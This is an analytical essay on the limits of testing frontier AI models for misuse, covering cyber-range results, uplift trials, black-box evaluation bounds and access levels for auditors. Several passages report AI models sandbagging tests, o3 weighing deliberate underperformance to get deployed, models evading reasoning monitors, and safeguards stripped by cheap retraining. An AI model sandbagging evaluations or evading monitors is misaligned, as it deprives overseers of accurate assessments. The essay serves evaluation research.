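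The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test advanced models. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the same model in 6 of 10. The later version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts according to Yellow, and in 2 according to gentic.news.

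If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, the earlier formula shows that 3 successes in 10 would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and 6 in 10 about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore be enough to double the number of completed attacks. Real attempts don't fit the formula exactly, because a model can try a failed step again.

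AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. It represents a company doing commercially sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

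GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed all its runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

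The results have many caveats, most of which Zorz (2026) sets out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI ran the models with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the runs show what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them. The network had automated protection but no security team and no human or AI responders. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which gave them a better start than AISI intended. The goal was narrow, and the network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

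The missing defenders and the router error probably matter most, and both made the task easier. In other ways the range was harder than a real network, because it had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old equipment that makes real networks easier to enter. AISI also noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

For listing misuses, comparing models is more informative than looking at the absolute result. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on single tasks, and the two look similar. They averaged 100% and 94% respectively on simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. Those scores gave little sign that one model would complete every finished run of Zero Energy and the other none. Irregular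 also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, though the two testers may have meant different things by "hardened".

OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for instance, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later gave the rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI said its own results supported the rating for both models.

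Long before 2026, every defender's list of threats included a model breaking into a company network. But AISI had not listed the particular routes through Zero Energy, even though it had designed that network. The details defenders need to block an attack may not exist until a model works them out.

### What a single measure misses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers could use perplexity to compare models and as a basis for common safety standards, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). But loss leaves out the second stage, in which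 *reinforcement learning* teaches a model to solve science problems and write code by rewarding it for good answers.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show how much that omission matters. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Models | Loss after the first stage | Index score |
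|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127, 142.5 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | nearly the same for all three | 130, 133 and 140 |

Someone watching only the loss would think GPT-4o and o3 were the same model. They would also think GPT-4.5 was better than o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least a model can do but leaves open how much more it can do, which is mostly what a defender needs to know.

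The comparison is a little rough because, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Neither problem would explain a gap of 22 points between two OpenAI models with the same loss. But the index is also an average, which limits what it can show. A model could acquire a dangerous new skill that none of the benchmarks cover without its score changing.

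Kaplan wants to replace a single limit on loss with three measures: an index of ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would be a clear improvement, but someone would still have to choose in advance what to measure.

### Abilities that grow after release

What people can get out of a model keeps growing after its training ends. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to each question raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to its weights. Anyone who had tested the model in good faith a month earlier would have greatly underestimated its ability to solve these problems.

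Prompts are only one source of such gains. Users can also give a model a web browser or a programming environment, let it work for longer, have several copies work together, or train it further. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed these methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the methods improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

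*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more recent case. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attack against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. In its first runs, Claude ended up refusing to continue, saying that nobody could improve on the existing work. The researcher replied that models tend not to try because they assume such problems are impossible, and that they need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its own team of agents.

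After that, the researcher set Claude to work on the seven-round version and sent three more substantive messages over three days, all in effect asking for harder and more original work. The model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is far from practical even against seven rounds, and it does not affect the full cipher. But a few encouraging sentences, spelling mistakes included, were enough to get the model to find it, and a tester who stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model could not.

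Any test before release measures only what a model can do with the methods known at the time. Attackers will also have methods developed later. They have more time than testers do and far outnumber them.

### Altered models and combined models

The developer of a closed model can see how customers use it and tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded, because it cannot recall them. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that the original safeguards are also easy to remove. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor to retrain Meta's Llama 2 models, after which the largest refused only about 1% of harmful requests in one test.

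Retraining can also add skills. Ganguli and colleagues warned that letting people train a model on new data makes its range of abilities much wider and harder to predict. A developer listing the misuses of an open-weight model would therefore have to include the misuses of every model that somebody could make from it. However, independent researchers can also study open weights, and some will notice dangers that the developer missed, though they cannot recall the copies either.

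Attackers can also misuse models without altering them, by combining them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt studied an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a model that refuses little but is too weak to do the job. The attacker gives the strong model the difficult parts that look innocent and the weak model the easy parts that are plainly harmful. Across tasks such as writing insecure code and manipulative posts, the pair succeeded far more often than either model alone. A weak model could also do some of the splitting. The espionage group of 2025 used a simpler form of this method when it divided an intrusion into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to Claude.

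A developer who tests its own model thoroughly and honestly can miss all of this, because the danger comes from combining the model with other models and tools. There is little hope of testing the combinations. A hundred models and ordinary software tools make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the number grows with every release. Nearly all of these are surely harmless, but nobody knows which ones to leave out. Attackers usually need some understanding of a job to split it well, so the method probably helps competent criminals more than beginners.

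### More purposes than any team can imagine

General-purpose models accept text on any subject and aren't designed for one particular use. Most products are, and people who misuse them have to work against the design. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of a model's competence can stay unknown until someone happens to type the right request. With very little effort, they got language models to work as simple recommendation systems, and were surprised that larger models did this better. They also asked models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use models for this, but tested it to show how a harmful ability can emerge unnoticed in a system built for something else.

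Designing a product for one purpose does not necessarily limit what people can use its model for. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could steer the game to any topic and so use it as a general model.

The attack on HAWK is the clearest recent example of a model ability that the developer had not known about. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method computers use to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a competition to choose new US standards. Experts had examined it over two years and two rounds of review.

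When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it already knew that the model could find programming errors in cryptographic software. Finding errors in the underlying mathematics is a different task. HAWK's security rests on the difficulty of a problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a lattice could use it for an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Several copies of the model worked on this question as a team, reading the published research and running computations. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable. Another developed it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack worked.

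Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. The attack halves the effective size of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the estimated work of breaking a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and no product used the scheme. The HAWK team withdrew it anyway, because it would have lost most of its appeal with keys twice as long.

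Finding the flaw can fairly be seen as a success for the standard, but it is less reassuring about the model. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the point of the competition is to find such flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. Anthropic agrees, and recalls that an earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Flaws have therefore surfaced late in the process before, and people find them too. But Anthropic also states that only a year earlier, language models could not analyse even the most basic ciphers. A criminal group could raise $100,000, and would not have reported the flaw to the designers.

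The episode also shows how a use can get onto a list after someone tries it. Somebody with a week to spare and a large budget asked a model to try codebreaking. As a result, Anthropic and academic partners have published a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, which testers can now use to check every new model. Five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 of the full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

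### Are aggregate trends enough for planning?

Defenders may not need a list of everything a model could be used for. A town can buy salt and snowploughs without knowing when the first storm will come, and Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather could support similar planning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 also supports this view, because it proved right without relying on a detailed description of any attack.

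The trends are less steady than this suggests. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, loss, a measure of error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Radar Digital reports that measures of ability did not speed up to match, and that researchers disagree about why. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have badly underestimated the fall in loss, while one who later assumed that ability had accelerated as much as loss would have overestimated the gain in ability.

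Measures built from benchmarks have a different problem, because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, which was also used to test Gopher, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and Understanding AI notes that companies have stopped reporting the results. Such a benchmark is useful only when models neither fail nor pass nearly everything. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything between two generations.

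Even a perfectly steady trend would help planners with only some decisions. It can justify a larger security budget, faster software updates and regular practice at recovering from an attack, since these help against almost any kind of intrusion. But it cannot show which of forty candidate signature schemes needs another look, or which two harmless products a fraudster will combine. For those decisions, defenders need to know what a particular model can do, and they can find out only by testing it.

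## What can testing a model from outside prove about its misuse?

A tester who can only send prompts to a model can still learn a lot about it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the main methods for testing whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers run automated assessments, ask experts to try to draw out harmful help (*red-teaming*), and run trials comparing people who have the model with people who do not. These methods measure different things, and readers can easily conclude more from a result than the method supports.

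### What each test measures

The cheapest automated assessment is a set of questions with known answers. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A score like that measures a model's knowledge, but not whether the model would share it with a hostile actor or whether that person could use it. Agent tasks such as the Zero Energy range test more, because the model has to do the work itself. They cover most of a cyberattack, which happens on computers, but making a biological weapon still requires somebody to work in a laboratory.

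*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models in several ways, using questions about chemistry and biology. It measured how much hazardous knowledge each model revealed in multiple-choice questions, how well it kept refusing under repeated pressure, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they refused, and the models that refused best did not give less usable answers when they complied. A regulator who saw only the refusal scores would have learned little about how usable the harmful answers were.

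Jin and colleagues also checked their AI grader against three human experts. It ranked the answers in a similar order, but its scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' for refusals and 18.4 points higher for harm, on a 100-point scale. They therefore use its scores to rank models, not to measure how dangerous any one of them is. Many automated tests depend on AI graders, so a headline figure that has not been checked against human grading deserves some suspicion.

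### Trials with and without the model

Uplift trials come closest to what defenders want to know, because they measure how much a model helps a person. RAND's 2024 exercise on planning a biological attack was an early one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that it had 15 teams, used models from the summer of 2023, and produced a *p*-value of 0.64. If the model had made no difference, luck would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about two times in three. So the exercise gave no evidence of uplift, but with only 15 teams it could have missed quite a large effect.

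Two trials published in February 2026, both using models from mid-2025, seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores were available.

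In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

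The most likely explanation is that the trials measured different obstacles. Answering a hard question about a procedure takes knowledge, which the models had. Carrying out the procedure also takes manual skill and the right materials, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing estimates from such different designs at all. The laboratory result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it, and METR reports that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

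The laboratory trial was still far from showing that the models made no difference. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

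In the largest trial, run at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

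The same trial shows that the result depends on what the model's help is compared with. The specialists rated the instructions in 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon, as at least equal to an expert's. That passed Amazon's threshold for expert-level instruction in all four areas. If Amazon had looked only at the quality of the model's help, it would have flagged all four areas, including three where the trial found no material gain over the internet. But nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the better measure, the gain over the internet, depends on specialists' guesses about what would have worked.

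The newest trial is much smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the company compared its Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3, before deciding whether to release it. Twenty novices planned how to reconstruct one dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's unusual result had a large influence. The company wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". The result does not support that conclusion, because a trial this small can miss a very large difference. If the outcome had been a simple pass or fail, with ten people in each group, one success against six would still have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

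All these recent trials tested novices. The actors most able to do great harm may be trained biologists or states, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says even a modest improvement could matter more for them. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success at something new is harder to define. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running, so its result was already partly out of date when it appeared.

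### Why a success proves more than a failure

A tester can prove that a model is able to do a task by getting it to succeed once, but a failure shows only that the model failed with these prompts, tools and time limits. Claude's early refusal to keep working on the shortened AES cipher was a failure of this kind.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone did better on many of the question sets than the novices who were using them, so the trial underestimated what a more skilled user could have got from the models. METR points out that 40% of the participants with models in the laboratory trial never uploaded a photograph of their experiment to ask what had gone wrong. A hostile actor has months to practise, and may get better at such things in that time.

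A success can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answers during training or the task may be a poor substitute for the real one. In the two February trials, for example, anyone who extrapolated from the fourfold gain on a computer would have expected far more people to succeed in the laboratory than did. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but not how much the task has to do with harm.

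### How many prompts are enough?

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how little a large number of harmless answers can prove. Srivastava considers a model that behaves safely on almost every input and unsafely on a small set of inputs called triggers. Let *e* be the probability that a test prompt is a trigger, and *d* the probability that a prompt in real use is one. Srivastava gives the example of a driverless car that was tested on very few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows. Here *e* is tiny and *d* is close to 1. For misuse, a trigger might be a wording that gets past a model's refusals, or a request that no tester thought of and that the model handles very well.

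A single random test prompt misses the triggers with probability 1 − *e*. If the tester sends *m* independent prompts, they all miss with probability (1 − *e*)ᵐ. To bring that probability down to *h*, it is enough to send

*m* ≥ ln(1/*h*) ÷ *e*

prompts, where ln is the natural logarithm. (The true minimum is very slightly lower. With *e* at 1 in 1,000 and *h* at 5%, the formula gives 2,996 prompts, and 2,995 would do.)

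Suppose instead that the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test prompts. A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 300,000 prompts.

The tester also wants to know how much harm the model will do in use. Srivastava measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and defines *L*, the loss gap, as the difference between the average harm on triggers and on all other inputs. Now imagine two models that give identical answers except on triggers, where one is safe and the other is not. Their true risks in use differ by at least *d* × *L*. If no test prompt is a trigger, the tester sees the same answers from both models and can only guess which one is under test. That guess is wrong at least half the time, and a wrong guess puts the estimate off by at least half the difference in risk. Multiplying these together gives a lower bound on the average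 error for at least one of the two models, whatever method the tester uses:

average error ≥ (*d* × *L* ÷ 4) × (1 − *e*)ᵐ.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a test of 10,000 prompts. The last column shows the worst case, in which the user sends a trigger every time (*d* = 1) and the loss gap is as large as possible (*L* = 1).

| Share of test prompts that are triggers | Chance that 10,000 prompts include one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance | Lower bound on average error |
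|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 3,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 30,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | about 3 million | 0.25 |

The bound is favorable to the tester. Someone with no information about which model is under test could not get the average error below 0.5 in this example.

If ordinary customers meet triggers as rarely as testers do, *d* equals *e* and the bound shrinks to almost zero. A hostile actor raises *d* by searching for triggers. If one random attempt in 100,000 hits a trigger, finding one takes 100,000 attempts on average. If a thousand people make a hundred attempts each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. That person can then reuse the trigger and share it, which makes *d* equal to 1 for everyone who has it. The provider of a closed model might notice such a search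 in its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs to check.

### How far the result reaches

The calculation fits a large fixed set of prompts well. It fits red-teaming badly, because a good red-teamer notices what nearly worked and tries something close to it. Srivastava also considers testers who adapt in this way, and constructs a case in which it does not help them. A random rule scatters the triggers among the inputs, so earlier answers give no clue to where the next trigger is. The bound on average error becomes

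average error ≥ (*e* × *L* ÷ 4) × (1 − *m* × *e*).

With 10,000 prompts, *e* at 1 in 100,000 and *L* at 1, the bound is about 0.000002, which is negligible. It is so small because triggers without any pattern are as hard for users to find as for testers. Their expected share of real use is therefore also *e*, so the large gap between testing and use disappears.

Srivastava restores the gap against adaptive testers only by giving the user information that the tester lacks. In the proof, this information is a cryptographic key that lets its holder construct triggers at will and that no feasible search would reveal. Someone who has found a rare trigger and kept it private has a similar but weaker advantage, since a determined tester could still find it. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary red-teaming must fail against ordinary attackers.

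Srivastava also states that these bounds describe worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The proofs assume a model that gives no hint of its triggers on any other input. Real weaknesses probably do leave hints, since requests similar to one that works usually work in part. The bounds still limit what outside testing can prove. A developer who reports 10,000 harmless answers has shown that harmful ones are probably rarer than about 1 in 3,300 among prompts of that sort, but has shown nothing about other sorts of prompts. Srivastava shows that a tester who can read the right signals inside the model escapes this limit, provided the readings are accurate enough.

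### Why behaviour gives no upper limit on ability

Even with unlimited prompts, another problem would remain, and it concerns the tester more than the model. An examiner with normal colour vision can catch someone who cannot tell red from green by showing them two cards that differ only in colour, because the person has to give the same answer to both. But someone who can see the difference can always answer as if they could not, and no number of cards will expose them.

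Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, develops this asymmetry into a theory. Any system, human or machine, sorts its inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Mahran calls this sorting a partition. If a model's partition is at least as fine as the tester's, the model can distinguish inputs well enough to pass any test the tester can grade. In principle, it can also copy the behaviour of any system with a coarser partition, and if the copy is exact, its answers won't reveal the imitation. If the model's partition is coarser than the tester's at some point, the model must give the same answer to two inputs that need different ones, and a thorough test will catch the error.

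A pass therefore shows the minimum a model can distinguish, but no result shows the maximum without a further assumption. A failure shows that the model lacks an ability only if it was performing as well as it could. Mahran calls this cooperation, and concludes that a safety case must assume cooperation if it uses behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks an ability.

Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluations can establish lower limits on a model's ability but not upper ones, because testers might not have tried hard enough. Mahran adds that trying harder with the same model cannot raise the lower limit, because it depends on what the tester can perceive. A more perceptive tester can raise it, and so can a group of testers who notice different things. This dependence on the tester is a problem when the models being tested already outperform most specialists on specialist questions.

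The theory shows that an exact imitation exists, not that a model could work one out, and the imitator would have to know how the weaker system behaves. It also concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other but can't do anything else with them. Like Srivastava's bounds, the theory limits what testing can prove, but many failures by a model with no reason to underperform are still decent evidence that it can't do a task.

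### When a model behaves differently under test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. It also reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In one evaluation from 2025, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included a suspicion that it might be facing a test and a discussion of whether to do badly on purpose in order to be deployed.

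Mahran summarises a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, who instructed models to underperform while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2% to 6% when the models had no information about it, and 16% to 36% when they knew about it and had instructions to avoid it. Most attempts still failed to get past the monitor, and trying to stay unnoticed made most models worse at underperforming.

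In these experiments researchers instructed models to underperform or gave them a reason to, so the figures show that tests are vulnerable but not how often real tests go wrong. Even rare underperformance can severely damage a test's validity. In Srivastava's terms, a model that behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like a test pushes *e* towards zero. The formula for the number of prompts then doesn't help, because more prompts of the same kind will also miss the behaviour. Testers have to make their prompts look like real use, and a single unrealistic detail can give the test away.

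Sandbagging does not always increase the risk of misuse. A model that did badly on every question about weapons, whoever asked, would also be of little use to a customer planning an attack. The danger comes when something restores the ability after the test. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability, as Mahran recounts. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so a low score for such a model may be out of date within a week of its release.

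### When tests can no longer rule a danger out

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the finding that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They say that tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because real work is messier than a benchmark, and the laboratory trial fits this pattern. Under-elicitation and sandbagging can instead make tests understate what a model can do. A developer may not know whether a test result was too high or too low, so it cannot correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount.

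For several years this mattered less, because the models were weak. A model that cannot answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to guide a beginner through a much harder project, so a poor score on an easy test was reasonable evidence of safety. METR describes how that evidence disappeared once models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. The benchmarks could no longer clearly rule out that a model was dangerous, but high scores were not clear evidence that it was, as the laboratory trial later showed.

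Some developers added stricter safeguards to their 2025 releases because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was one of these releases. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision because they had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire such weapons. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, of around 8 to 10 people.

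These releases reversed the usual burden of proof, since the developers acted because nobody could show that the models were safe, without waiting for proof that they were dangerous. That was sensible, because a failure to show danger proves little. But the approach has drawbacks. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientists, and if developers must act whenever danger remains possible, they will have to do so for nearly every capable model from now on. METR wants companies to build and refine safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, since the recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to develop.

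Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk later converged notably, after they saw the laboratory result and each other's predictions. They also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They therefore treated even a dramatic trial result as one piece of evidence among several.

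### Is strong elicitation with a safety margin good enough?

Developers cannot prove by outside testing that a model will never be misused, just as engineers cannot prove that a bridge will never fall down. Engineers test a bridge with heavy loads, set the legal limit well below what it withstood, and inspect it regularly. Developers can similarly test a model with good tools, generous budgets, skilled prompters and its refusals removed, and set an alert threshold well below the dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind uses such thresholds. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that any model it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous level.

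The password experiments support this approach, since they show that strong elicitation finds abilities that casual testing misses. Trials can also give practical upper limits on how much a model helps. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than roughly tripled a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. That limit applies only to those models, people and tasks, but a defender could use it for planning. Demanding proof before trusting any test is too strict a standard, because people also rely on bridges without proof that they are safe.

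Engineers can estimate the margin they need because they know how steel behaves and how much traffic to expect, but a margin for an AI model has to cover prompting methods and tools that nobody has invented yet. Some of these may bring gains as large as "Let's think step by step" did. The margin is even harder to judge for long tasks, such as AISI's 32-step attack, because a small gain on each step can multiply the number of completed attempts. A gap that looks large enough when measured on single steps may be the difference between a model that almost always fails the whole task and one that often completes it.

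A developer must also choose which ability to measure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument of this type in detail. The argument is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, but it has the same structure as an argument about misuse. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because it would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an understanding of its own situation, and tests showed that it did not have both.

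The six reviewers found that ordinary software accidents had caused severe harm without any such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 an error in newly installed code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change went through a privileged channel and the normal checks failed to stop it. Even a perfect measurement of stealth would not have revealed such a route to harm. The reviewers also point out that the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve, so a safety case should state which observations would invalidate it.

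For a misuse already on the list, strong elicitation with a margin is a reasonable basis for releasing a closed model. The developer can test again when new methods appear, and METR says the developer can tighten the safeguards if later results are worse. This reasoning does not apply to an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies and the margin has to last as long as people keep them. It also does not apply to a misuse missing from the list, because nobody has chosen which ability to measure or what level of it should count as a warning.

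## How much does access to a model's internals help?

A tester who sees only a model's outputs cannot show that it lacks an ability, because they may never send the prompt that would reveal it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside assessors also need to inspect models, retrain them and read how developers built them. At the time, outside assessors of the leading commercial models mostly had little more access than customers did. Some companies wanted access to stay limited. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

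### What each level of access adds

Each level of access in the table below allows tests that the levels listed above it do not. Access to documents is separate, and an assessor can have it with or without access to the model.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What this adds | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read the answers | Shows what a customer could get | Abilities that no prompt has drawn out |
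| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to answer differently | Shows how close a refusal came to failing | Prompts that nobody has tried |
| Retraining | Train the model on chosen examples and test it again | Brings out abilities that refusals or sandbagging hide | Abilities that nobody thought to train for |
| Weights and activations | Calculate which inputs cause failures, and read or change internal signals | Finds failures that guesswork would miss | Most of the model's workings, which nobody can yet interpret |
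| Documents | Read the training data, code, methods and internal test results | Shows where to look for problems | How the finished model behaves |

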